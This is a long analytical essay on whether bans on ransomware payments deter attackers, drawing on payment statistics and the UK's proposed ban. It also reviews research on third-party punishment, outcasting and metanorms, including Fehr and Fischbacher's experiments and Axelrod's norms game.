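In November 2023 the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023), a group of governments that work together against ransomware, published a joint statement on payments. Its main commitment was that "relevant institutions" answering to each member's national government "should not pay ransomware extortion demands", with the footnote "In accordance with domestic laws and regulations". The members also said they "strongly discourage anyone from paying a ransomware demand". The version Canada published lists 43 countries and Interpol.

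The statement sets no penalty and does not define "relevant institutions". In the United States it covers only federal agencies, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, and leaves out states, cities and companies. Pillsbury also reported that governments could make exceptions in emergencies, such as a hospital attack that endangers patients. The statement itself contains no such exception, only the footnote.

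Most ransom money comes from organisations the pledge does not cover. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, attributes about $366 million in payments over those three years to financial firms, $305 million to healthcare and $285 million to manufacturers.

A few American states have gone further and restricted ransom payments by their own public bodies. North Carolina's ban, the first, covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, according to StateScoop. It also forbids public bodies to communicate with the attackers, and Tennessee restricts payment too (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2024). Florida's law bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying, but omits educational institutions. Hunton's *North Carolina Becomes First State to Prohibit Public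 Entities from Paying Ransoms* describes a bill in Pennsylvania that would have let the governor authorise exceptions and one in New York that would also have covered private companies.

No published study appears to have measured whether these bans reduced attacks. Measuring this would be hard because each state suffers few attacks in a year, victims do not report them all, and payment rates were falling across the country when the bans took effect. The available evidence is opinion. Researchers who spoke to Government Technology doubted that bans would cut attacks, while a North Carolina official said that taking negotiation "off the table" let victims concentrate on restoring services. StateScoop quoted a warning that attackers might turn to organizations that could still pay.

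### Fewer victims pay, but attacks increase

Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, has the longest series of payment rates. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from its parent company, Veeam, reports that the share of Coveware's clients who paid fell from 36 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 19 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the rate rose slightly in the third quarter, but that nearly 80 per cent of incidents still ended without a payment.

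Other counts differ because they cover different victims. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, put the payment rate for 2025 at 28 per cent, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Among victims in the Sophos survey whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48 per cent paid, about the same as in earlier years. Sophos questioned organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries, whereas Coveware's caseload includes many data thefts that leave the victim's computers working. Much of the fall in Coveware's figures may therefore reflect a change in the kind of attack rather than more refusals by victims who cannot operate.

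Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments made in 2025 and expected the figure to reach $900 million as it identified more wallets. Its estimate for 2024 grew from $813 million to $892 million, so total payments probably changed little between the two years, while the number of claimed attacks rose by half. FinCEN counted about $1.1 billion in actual and attempted payments for 2023 and $734 million for 2024, using reports from American financial institutions. It links the fall to police operations against two large gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit.

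The number of attacks has kept rising. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports that gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, and that 117 gangs were active, up from 91 in the previous quarter. Gangs mainly list victims who have not paid, so more refusals lengthen the lists even if attacks stay level. But a fall in the payment rate from 30 to 24 per cent would lengthen them by only about 9 per cent, far too little to explain a 50 per cent rise.

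Attackers care about pR, and p is only part of it. Multiplying the share of clients who paid by the average payment gives a rough income per case:

| Caseload | Share paying | Average payment | Average income per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam, first quarter of 2026 | 23% | $681,000 | $157,000 |
| Veeam, second quarter of 2026 | 19% | $1,881,000 | $357,000 |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | just over 20% | $1,025,000 | about $210,000 |

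Income per case more than doubled in the quarter when the payment rate hit its record low, because a gang called Silent Ransom Group extracted a few very large sums from law firms. Among clients of the security company GuidePoint, however, income per case fell. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the share of clients who paid fell from 50 to just under 21 per cent in a year, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. Income per case therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000, though only about six clients paid in the later period. All these figures overstate what a typical attack earns, since many victims who ignore a demand never hire a negotiator and so aren't counted.

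Attackers' costs have fallen too, because gangs that only steal data skip the laborious work of encrypting a network. If the cost of an attack, k, fell from 10 to 2 in the model, more than 98 per cent of victims would have to refuse to pay before attacks became unprofitable.

Victims have good reasons to refuse apart from any norm against paying. Those with backups can restore their own files, and a promise to delete stolen data is worth little. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police seized LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 the software company Klue reportedly paid a gang to delete its customers' records, and another group then used samples of them for further extortion. Later that year, Silent Ransom Group's chat logs leaked and identified several victims that had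 paid to keep their incidents secret. Each such incident discourages payment more than a pledge without penalties does, because it lowers what victims can expect to get for their money.

### The British plan of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations. Medium and large businesses would have to report attacks. The government also promised £90 million to help smaller businesses defend themselves (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The measures are to go into a National Security Bill and are not yet law. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will cover extortion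 over stolen data alone and that violators will face sanctions, including fines.

The UK government had earlier planned a broader scheme. It received 273 responses to a consultation in 2025, and nearly three quarters supported the targeted ban. Under a "payment prevention regime", victims outside the ban would have had to tell officials before paying, and officials could have blocked payments that would breach sanctions. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the new announcement did not mention this regime. The government also dropped its hope of making every victim report. Medium and large organisations must report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but they need to disclose a payment only after making it.

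Officials who learn of a planned payment can offer a decryption tool, trace the wallet or stop the transfer. A report made after payment helps investigators and future victims, but the gang already has the money.

The government will tell infrastructure companies privately whether the ban covers them, without publishing a list. A spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim may pay. In the model, such secrecy works only if the ban covers a large share of all targets. Participants in a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated that British victims were probably a single-digit percentage of the world's total. If the ban covered 5 per cent of a gang's targets, a payment rate of 15 per cent would fall to 14.25 per cent, a change the gang would hardly notice.

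Hospitals and councils are easier to recognise, so the ban could protect them better if gangs choose their victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* quotes Chainalysis's view that attackers are "highly opportunistic" and exploit whatever weakness they find. If so, a ban will save few hospitals from attack, but it will also send few attackers to private companies. Silent Ransom Group, which studies law firms' staff pages before phoning the partners, is the kind of gang that would switch to other targets.

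### Hospitals, secret payments and punished victims

The most serious objection to bans concerns hospitals, where ransomware attacks can kill patients. In June 2024 a gang attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack, cited in UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), delayed more than 11,000 appointments. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

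Both sides accept that attacks kill, as these deaths show. A ban causes more deaths only where paying would have restored care sooner, and often it would not. Synnovis did not pay, but Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, paid $22 million in 2024 and still spent weeks restoring its services, while a second gang demanded more money for the same data. Some victims do recover faster by paying. The casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay in 2023 and estimated its losses at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Its rival Caesars, which a related group attacked at about the same time, reportedly paid some $15 million and kept its casinos running.

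A ban may also lead victims to pay in secret. A victim that would lose 300 by refusing and 100 by paying will obey only if the expected fine exceeds 200. If the authorities discover one secret payment in four, the fine itself has to exceed 800. Once a company has paid in secret, the gang can also threaten to reveal the crime. *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise* (Flores Bustamante and Vish, 2026) reports that participants in an international exercise in October 2025 said less fear of regulators would encourage victims to report earlier.

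Some victims hide ransom payments even where no ban exists. Uber paid two hackers $100,000 in 2016 and disguised the payment as a reward for finding a security flaw. Defenders of bans can also point out that ransom payments are easier to trace than cash, since FinCEN found that 97 per cent of reported payments used bitcoin, whose transactions are public. Public bodies have auditors and published accounts, so they are less able than private firms to hide a large payment, which is a reason to apply a ban to them first.

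Slaughter and May's *Ransomware reform* reports that respondents to the British consultation also worried about "revictimising victims" and about banks that process a payment without knowing that it is illegal. The concern about victims is strong when a small organisation faces ruin without help from the state, but weaker when an organisation neglected its backups because it expected to pay. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models backup spending and the decision to pay together, since the first affects the second, and asks whether payers should face penalties. A penalty that companies know about in advance gives them a reason to prepare, but only if they can afford to. The bans would be fairer, and probably more effective, if governments paid for emergency recovery teams first.

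Ministers can try to answer the hospital objection with exemptions. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the British ban would have "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. But gangs would learn from an exemption for threats to life which threats to make. If everyone else refused and 15 per cent of hospitals paid under the exemption, hospitals would be the only profitable targets left. Requiring a minister's permission for each payment, as the Pennsylvania bill required the governor's, would make the outcome less predictable for the gang, but the minister would have to decide before the deadline, with patients waiting, whether the case justified paying.

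## Punishment by people who were not harmed

A ban on paying ransoms places the burden of resistance on the victim. If outsiders punish the coercer instead, people who were not harmed share that burden. Their penalty is the term S in the coercer's calculation. Since the early 2000s, economists and anthropologists have studied how willing people are to impose such penalties, mostly using small sums of money and mostly looking at punishment for selfishness rather than for threats.

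### Retaliation, punishment and outcasting

Suppose a gang tells a shopkeeper to pay for "protection" or lose the shop's windows. The shopkeeper might slash the tyres of the gang's van, which is retaliation, or second-party punishment. A neighbour whom the gang has left alone might testify against it at some personal risk, which is third-party punishment. Every shop, bank and garage in town might also refuse to serve the gang's members. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use the title word for this kind of refusal, which denies rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. A boycott by unharmed neighbours is both outcasting and third-party punishment, because "outcasting" refers to the method and "third-party" to the people who use it.

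Iceland between about 930 and 1262 had courts and a legislature but no police, army or public prosecutors, so victims had to sue wrongdoers themselves. A defendant who lost a minor case owed a fine of three marks, and one who did not pay faced "lesser outlawry", meaning three years of exile and the loss of their property. A lesser outlaw who stayed in Iceland became a full outlaw, exiled for life, whom anyone could kill without penalty. People who sheltered an outlaw risked outlawry themselves. Few Icelanders could survive the climate without their neighbours' help, so exclusion was a serious punishment.

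The system was still violent, however. The person who won the case against a full outlaw had a duty to kill him, and an outlaw could earn a reprieve by killing three other outlaws. Outcasting can work without force only when the punishers control the benefit they are withholding. A country can stop buying an aggressor's oil without using force, but a port that orders an unsafe tanker to stay in harbour may need force to stop the captain from sailing.

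Outcasting also works only if the target has something to lose. Hathaway and Shapiro's example in 2011 was Burma, which was already so isolated that other countries had little left to withdraw. A ransomware gang that is paid in bitcoin and operates from a country that tolerates it is similarly hard to exclude. Exclusion can hurt the punisher too. Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling, and arbitrators allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year. By 2011 it had not done so, partly because it bought 58 per cent of its imports from the United States. Too much exclusion can also destroy the cooperation it is meant to protect, so most treaties that use outcasting require a ruling first, as the World Trade Organization does.

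### Observers who pay to fine the selfish

In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether uninvolved people would pay to punish. They put 66 students in Zurich into groups of three. A divider received 100 points and could give up to half of them to a recipient who had none. An observer had 50 points and could spend them to punish the divider, who lost three points for each one spent. The students earned about $17 on average. They played once and never learned who the others were, so an observer had nothing to gain by punishing.

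About 60 per cent of the observers punished dividers who gave less than half. A divider who gave nothing lost 42 points on average and so kept 58, slightly more than the 50 from an equal split. Dividers lost about 0.84 points for each point by which their gift fell short of half.

If outsiders punished threats at the same rate, S would be 84 per cent of G. With G = 10 and C = 5, a coercer would need a probability of concession of about 0.89 instead of 0.33. That would prevent many threats, but not those against targets who are almost sure to concede. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, point out that Fehr and Fischbacher acknowledged that the shortfall could result from their design, which had only one observer. Two observers who each punished this much would together deduct 1.68 points for every point withheld, provided that neither relied on the other to punish.

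In a second experiment, 72 students took part in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains by cheating, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Each of two players could keep 10 points or pass them to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points passed. A player who kept the points while the partner passed theirs finished with 40, compared with 30 if both had passed. Eleven of the 24 observers punished such a player. Including the observers who did not punish, the average punishment took away about 10 points, almost exactly the gain from cheating. When both players had kept their points, only five observers punished, and the average loss was less than two points.

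Observers seem to excuse bad behaviour when the other side behaves just as badly. This could weaken a norm against coercive commitments in a commitment race, where each party can claim that it committed only because the other was about to.

Victims punish more severely than observers do. In another of Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, 92 students could penalise their own divider in one round and a stranger's divider in another. For each point a divider's gift fell short of an equal split, victims deducted about 1.36 points, which made stinginess unprofitable, while outsiders deducted about 0.62. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* describes a similar gap in a game about repaying trust. Participants also punished when the offender would never learn of the penalty, although they spent less on it. Hidden punishment cannot deter anyone, so part of their motive must have been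 retribution. A desire for retribution makes an outsider's threat to punish more believable, since the outsider may carry it out even at a loss.

### The same game in fifteen societies

Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran such games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya and wage workers in Accra. The divider split a day's local wage. An observer with half a day's wage could give up a fifth of it to take 30 per cent of a day's wage from the divider.

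Two-thirds of observers paid to punish a divider who gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28 per cent among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia to over 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, people punished unequal divisions more often than equal ones. Sex, age, schooling and income explained little of the difference between populations. Populations may therefore agree that an act is wrong but differ greatly in how many people will pay to punish it.

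These figures measure willingness to punish and provide little evidence about deterrence. A divider who kept everything and paid the fine still had 70 per cent of the money, compared with 50 per cent for an equal split, so keeping everything was more profitable even where almost everyone punished it. Populations that punished more also gave more in a separate game without punishment. Either habit could have encouraged the other, or both could have a common cause.

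Children also develop an inclination to punish wrongs done to others. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The study found similarities in how third-party punishment develops and how social norms influence it.

Critics suspected that the standard design exaggerates how much observers punish. Observers usually state in advance what they would do about each possible division, and may overestimate how angry they would be. They may also envy a divider who has more money. *Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013) reports an experiment designed to remove these influences, in which victims punished unfairness but witnesses did not. In *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment* (2016), Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand varied the observer's wealth and whether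 observers stated their choices in advance. Neither change made a significant difference, and punishment was associated with anger, not envy. The dispute is unresolved, so it is safer to treat the 60 per cent in Zurich as a result of that setting than as a general rate.

### What the punisher gains

*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) proposes that punishing a stranger's selfishness signals that the punisher is trustworthy. In its model, punishing is a smaller net burden for trustworthy people, because they gain more from the victim's gratitude and have more allies to protect them from reprisals. People looking for a reliable partner therefore have reason to choose a punisher.

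One experiment tested whether people put more trust in those who punish selfishness. In each pair of online participants, one could pay to fine a selfish stranger. The other, knowing what the first had done, then decided how much money to entrust to them. Across 397 pairs, participants sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent people who had not punished. Punishers were also more trustworthy, returning 8 percentage points more.

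The effect shrank when people could also show their character by sharing money with someone. The share who punished fell from 41 to 30 per cent, punishers received only 4 points more trust, and they were no more trustworthy than anyone else. Sharing money raised trust by 37 points. *Punishment*, a review of the evolution of punishment, notes that third-party punishers may benefit when their future partners know their record. A good reputation can therefore make up for some of what punishers lose by enforcing a norm, but only if the punishment is public and there is no more attractive way to earn the reputation. A government that can win the same goodwill by sending aid to a threatened country may do that instead of punishing the aggressor. Aid helps the target hold out, which lowers q, but it does not add to S.

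### Are lone punishers rare outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala accepted in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012) that people punish in experiments, but found little evidence that individuals do so at a personal loss in ordinary life. Accounts of small societies without courts mostly describe gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which place little burden on the punisher. When such groups use violence, they usually agree on it first, so that no one person bears the risk. On this view, experiments can show that people want to punish without showing that this desire holds societies together.

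A field experiment by the economists Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis, *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), supports Guala. They staged small offences, such as littering, in Athens's main subway station, and few bystanders objected. In a survey, people cited fear of the offender's reaction as a reason for not objecting.

Anthropologists have found much stronger enforcement by groups. In *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied 88 recent raids by the Turkana, about half a million nomadic herders in East Africa without a central government of their own. Raiding parties had several hundred men, many of whom were neither relatives nor regular companions. Each had good reason to hang back, because he could be killed while the whole community shared the benefits. Some men did desert or behave like cowards. If other Turkana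 discussed a man's conduct and agreed that he was at fault, his age-mates might beat him and make him give up an animal.

The Turkana who punished deserters had more at stake than a student in a Zurich experiment, since they might need the same men in the next raid. But their punishment worked without police or prisons, among people who were often strangers, and for raids in which they could die.

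In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues examined 3,961 passages of ethnography from 60 mostly non-industrial societies. They found third-party punishment in about 94 per cent of the societies and retaliation by victims in 67 per cent. In a preliminary count of 1,176 passages describing punishment on behalf of the wider community, 38 per cent involved formal institutions, 27 per cent involved enforcement without them, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Among the community punishments described, the Mbuti of the Congo Basin used ridicule and ostracism, and the Copper Inuit chose someone to avenge a killing.

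The 94 per cent figure comes from a search of passages already indexed under topics such as offences and sanctions. The researchers counted ridicule and gossip as punishment and required only two confirmed passages per society, so the figure is good evidence that third-party punishment is widespread but weak evidence of how often a given offence leads to it. They also found that most of the punishment was collective and had the community's approval. These findings contradict the claim that third-party punishment is rare in small societies but agree with Guala about lone punishers. A community is therefore more likely to deter coercion if its members can first agree that an offence occurred and then act together than if it relies on individual outsiders to come forward.

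### Revenge against the punisher

Counter-punishment is retaliation against someone for having punished. Nikiforakis studied it in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008). Group members could fine one another for contributing too little to a common fund, then fine whoever had fined them. About a quarter of punishments provoked revenge. Members became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down.

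If one offender in four retaliates with a fine of 3, a punishment that costs 1 to impose ends up costing 1.75 on average. The danger is probably greater when the offender is a coercer, who has already shown a willingness and ability to hurt people. For example, a neighbour who testifies against a protection gang risks more than a subway passenger who tells someone to pick up their litter.

Medieval Icelandic law reduced the risk of punishing an offender. Nobody could sue a person for killing a full outlaw, and a court judgment made it easier to gather supporters and isolate the offender. Turkana warriors reduced the risk by acting as a group. Anonymous fines reduce it in experiments, but a public boycott or trade embargo cannot be anonymous.

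### Punishing those who cooperate

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared 16 cities in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Their 1,120 participants played in groups of four. Each member received 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token it received. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, while the group gained 0.6 overall. Members could then spend one token to deduct three from another member.

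When members could fine each other, groups in Boston contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while groups in Athens contributed fewer than 6. The difference was partly due to antisocial punishment, in which people fine members who contributed as much as they did or more. Antisocial punishment was common in cities such as Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, and was more frequent where civic norms and the rule of law were weak. Some of it may have been revenge by low contributors on people they suspected of fining them.

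All of these players had a stake in the project, but outsiders sometimes punish cooperators too. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) ran games in which a divider either kept $20 or split it equally, and an observer could then fine the divider $5 or $10. Unpaid observers fined 8 per cent of the dividers who shared and 51 per cent of those who kept everything. Among observers who received a five-cent bonus for each fine, the figures were 23 and 72 per cent.

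Both error rates matter for a norm against coercion. In the earlier union example, a penalty of 10 discouraged lawful strike threats once enforcers mistakenly punished more than one in ten of them. Unpaid observers mistakenly punished equal splits at just under that rate, and paid observers at far above it. Strikes are harder to judge than equal splits, so they might attract more mistakes.

Paying for punishment also made dividers less generous. In a single-round version with 950 participants, dividers shared less often when they knew the observer earned a bonus than when there was no observer. Unpaid observers made no difference in that version, though they kept sharing from declining further in a longer one. In a third experiment, Alam and Rai programmed the observer to fine every selfish divider and never a generous one, but over eight rounds dividers facing a "paid" observer still shared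 less than those facing an unpaid one. Sharing apparently fell more because dividers doubted the observer's motives than because fines were unjust.

A rule that allowed observers to fine only those who kept everything largely solved the problem. Iceland had a comparable safeguard, since a successful plaintiff received part of the outlaw's property only after a court had ruled. Many people do not see the need for such a safeguard. When Alam and Rai let 399 recipients choose their conditions, 42.5 per cent chose a paid punisher and 24.5 per cent an unpaid one. Choosing severe, paid punishers cut recipients' earnings by about 20 per cent compared with having no punisher.

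### Threats may provoke a different response

All these experiments concern people who keep too much or contribute too little. Experiments in which an uninvolved observer can punish someone for making a threat appear to be very rare, and none of the studies above includes one. The ultimatum game that Henrich and colleagues ran, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses, does not qualify. The rules impose that outcome, so the proposer never chooses to make a threat, and the player who punishes a low offer by refusing it is the person it shortchanges, not an observer.

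The nearest evidence comes from *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski. People played repeated rounds against computer programs, some of which followed a strategy that gave them a larger share of the gains from cooperation than their opponent. These programs earned more than the people they played against. But people punished them by holding back some cooperation, even when that cost the people money, and more generous programs earned more overall. As in the ultimatum game, only the target could punish.

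Observers may respond less to threats than to selfishness. A successful threat produces a payment that can look voluntary, so they may not notice the offence. They may also judge the result instead of the method. In Fehr and Fischbacher's game, penalties fell almost to zero as the division approached equality. If observers applied the same standard to coercion, someone who got an equal share of the profits by threatening to burn down a partner's shop might go unpunished. Outsiders may also hesitate to punish a kidnapper who still holds the hostage.

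On the other hand, a threat to kill or burn may make people much angrier than a stingy division does, and observers seem to punish out of anger. A modest change to the Zurich experiment could test this. The divider could be allowed to commit to destroying the recipient's money unless the recipient handed over a certain amount, and the observer could fine the divider for making this threat. Comparing these fines with the fines for the same final division without a threat would measure how much people object to the threat itself.

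## Who punishes those who do not punish

Outsiders who punish a coercer also protect people who did nothing to stop the coercion, so each outsider would rather leave the punishing to others. A metanorm, which calls for punishing those who do not punish, makes this second-order free-riding risky, but then somebody has to enforce the metanorm.

### Why each enforcer waits for the others

Suppose a coercer has eight neighbouring states. Each can impose a penalty of 0.5 on it, but loses 0.3 by doing so. Each penalty deters enough future threats to save each of the eight states 0.1, whichever state imposed it.

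| One state's choice | Its result if the other seven punish | Its result if nobody else punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.7 | 0 |

Doing nothing is better by 0.2 in both columns. If all eight states reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of the 0.5 it could have had. If all eight punish the coercer from the first section, S is 4. If only two do, S is 1, and the chance of concession the coercer needs falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

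Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers cannot become more than a modest share of the group, even if they personally gain more than they lose by punishing.

Under a metanorm, each of the other seven states imposes a fine of 0.05 on any state that did not punish, at a cost of 0.02 to itself. A state that does not punish then gets 0.35 instead of 0.7, so it does better to punish and get 0.5. But each of the seven would rather save its 0.02 and let the others do the fining. A rule requiring them to fine would itself need enforcing, as would every rule added after it.

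There are two ways to stop this regress. One depends on costs that shrink at each level, here from 0.3 to 0.02, and disappear while everyone complies. Henrich and Boyd showed that a weak tendency to copy the majority can then outweigh the temptation to shirk at some level, which also stabilizes the levels below it.

A single rule can also cover its own enforcement. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990), traders constantly change partners, and each must cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. Dealing honestly with a rule-breaker also breaks the rule. Suppose that honest trade earns each side 1, that a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2 while the partner loses 1, and that mutual cheating earns nothing. Nobody then gains by breaking the rule, provided each trader values the next deal at least half as much as the present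 one. However, every trader must know what each new partner did last time, and whether it was justified.

### Axelrod's norms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to find out whether a norm could survive when punishing is costly. Each of its 20 players has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. Both take one of eight values from 0 to 1, which the computer initially sets at random. The game then runs as follows:

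1. A player gets a chance to defect. The computer draws a number S between 0 and 1, the chance that any given other player will see the defection, and the player knows S.
2. The player defects if its boldness is greater than S. It gains 3, and each of the other 19 players loses 1.
3. Each player who sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The defector loses 9 for each punishment, and each punisher loses 2.
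4. After every player has had four chances to defect, a new generation replaces the old one. Players who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those as far below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random changes, or mutations, creep into the copies.

Each unpunished defection leaves the group 16 points worse off. Vengeful players can easily deter it. If all 19 other players would punish a defection they saw, and each has a 0.1 chance of seeing it (S = 0.1), a defector expects to lose 17.1 points for a gain of 3. But a player who punishes five defections in a round loses 10 points, while one who punishes none gets the same protection. Forgiving players therefore leave more copies of their strategy. As vengefulness declines, boldness starts to raise a player's score and the norm collapses.

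Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations each and got three quite different outcomes. He still concluded that the norm would usually collapse, and later work confirmed this.

He then added a metanorm. If a player sees a defection and does not punish it, each other player who notices can punish that player by 9 points, and again loses 2 points by doing so. The chance of noticing is again S, and vengefulness again determines the willingness to punish. If all 18 remaining players are fully vengeful, a player who does not punish a defection loses 18 × 9 × S, or 162S, points on average. This is more than the 2 points lost by punishing whenever S is above about 1.2 per cent. The norm became established in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defections "if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

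### The same game over a million generations

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm collapsed in almost every run, as Axelrod had expected. With it, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run, whatever the starting conditions.

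The norm collapses because the metanorm works too well. Once boldness is very low, hardly anyone defects, so vengeful and forgiving players score the same. Vengefulness can then drift down by chance, and by the time somebody defects, too few players may be willing to punish. The few remaining defections are also the least likely to be seen, so a player who ignores one runs little risk of being punished for it.

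Small changes to the model produced the same failure much sooner:

- With a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, vengefulness had longer to drift between mutations, and the norm collapsed sooner and more lastingly.
- When the cost and severity of punishing non-punishers were a tenth of Axelrod's figures, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover.
- When the computer chose which players to copy by comparing random pairs, the norm again collapsed quickly.

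The weaker metapunishment is probably the most realistic of these changes. In Axelrod's version, a player can gain 3 points a round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 by failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo quote the psychologists Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi, who observed that people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late for a meeting but seldom at those who don't complain about the lateness. With the weaker penalty, a player who lets a defection pass loses 16.2S instead of 162S, so punishing is worthwhile only when S exceeds about 12 per cent.

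Raising the payoff for defecting from 3 points to 10 had the opposite effect. The norm held in almost all runs, because players kept defecting often enough for others to notice who failed to punish. A norm against conquest that nobody has broken for decades may therefore be weaker than it looks, since governments have had no occasion to show whether they would still enforce it. This inference depends on Axelrod's assumption that players are as ready to punish non-punishers as they are to punish defectors. If the two traits could vary separately, players who obeyed the norm but never enforced it would gain an advantage.

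Galan and Izquierdo did not mean to criticise Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for such tests in 1986. They also conceded that real societies may change too fast for a model's long-run behaviour to matter. That concern applies to the million-generation runs but not to the runs with weaker metapunishment, where the norm failed early.

### Metanorms that serve the bully

A metanorm can sustain a rule whether or not the rule benefits the group. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proved this in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They studied a "moralistic" strategy of following a rule and punishing both those who break it and those who fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough, the strategy is stable once it is common, because anyone who departs from it does worse than those who keep to it.

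Suppose a gang demands 5 from each of 20 households. By custom, the villagers shun any household that refuses, and any that stays friends with one that refused. Each neighbour's shunning costs a household 1. A lone refuser saves 5 and loses 19, so everyone pays, although together they would be 100 better off if nobody did. The gang need not threaten anyone, because the villagers enforce its demand themselves. At least 16 households would have to refuse together to be better off than if they paid, since each would then lose only 4 from being shunned by the remaining neighbours.

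Axelrod's own example of a metanorm was similar. In communist countries, the authorities called on people to denounce an accused person and treated refusal as an offence. The economist George Akerlof had earlier described how a caste system can persist in the same way, if people who deal with an outcast become outcasts too.

In *Altruistic Punishment and the Origin of Cooperation* (2005), James Fowler disputed the "anything else" result. According to the abstract, which the blogger Dienekes (2005) reposted, punishment can enforce only strategies that make people better off. In Fowler's model, members can decline to take part in the joint activity, so a rule that leaves them worse off than going it alone would drive them away. This is less reassuring for victims of coercion, who often have nowhere to go. A shopkeeper may be able to move to another town, but a small state cannot move away from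 a large neighbour.

A community that adopts a metanorm makes its existing rules harder to change, whether or not they are right. If its members mistake a lawful strike for extortion, they will also punish people who decline to punish the strikers.

### Paying for enforcement

Several theories explain how enforcement could survive without an endless chain of metanorms. Each gives enforcers a different reason to take part.

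| Arrangement | Why people help to enforce | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A common fund | Non-payers are visible and face a fine | Members can agree on a collector |
| Loss of standing | Refusing to help a wrongdoer saves the cost of helping | Members need one another's help and know who did wrong |
| Joint action by a quorum | Sharing the work makes it cheap | Members keep their promises to act |
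| A judge who keeps records | Checking a partner's record protects the person who checks | The judge is honest, and cheats want to go on trading |

*The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), by the sociologist Toshio Yamagishi, reports an experiment with 48 groups of four people. Members could pay into a fund for punishing those who contributed least to the group's project. People who distrusted others contributed less to the project when there was no fund, but paid more into a fund that could punish severely.

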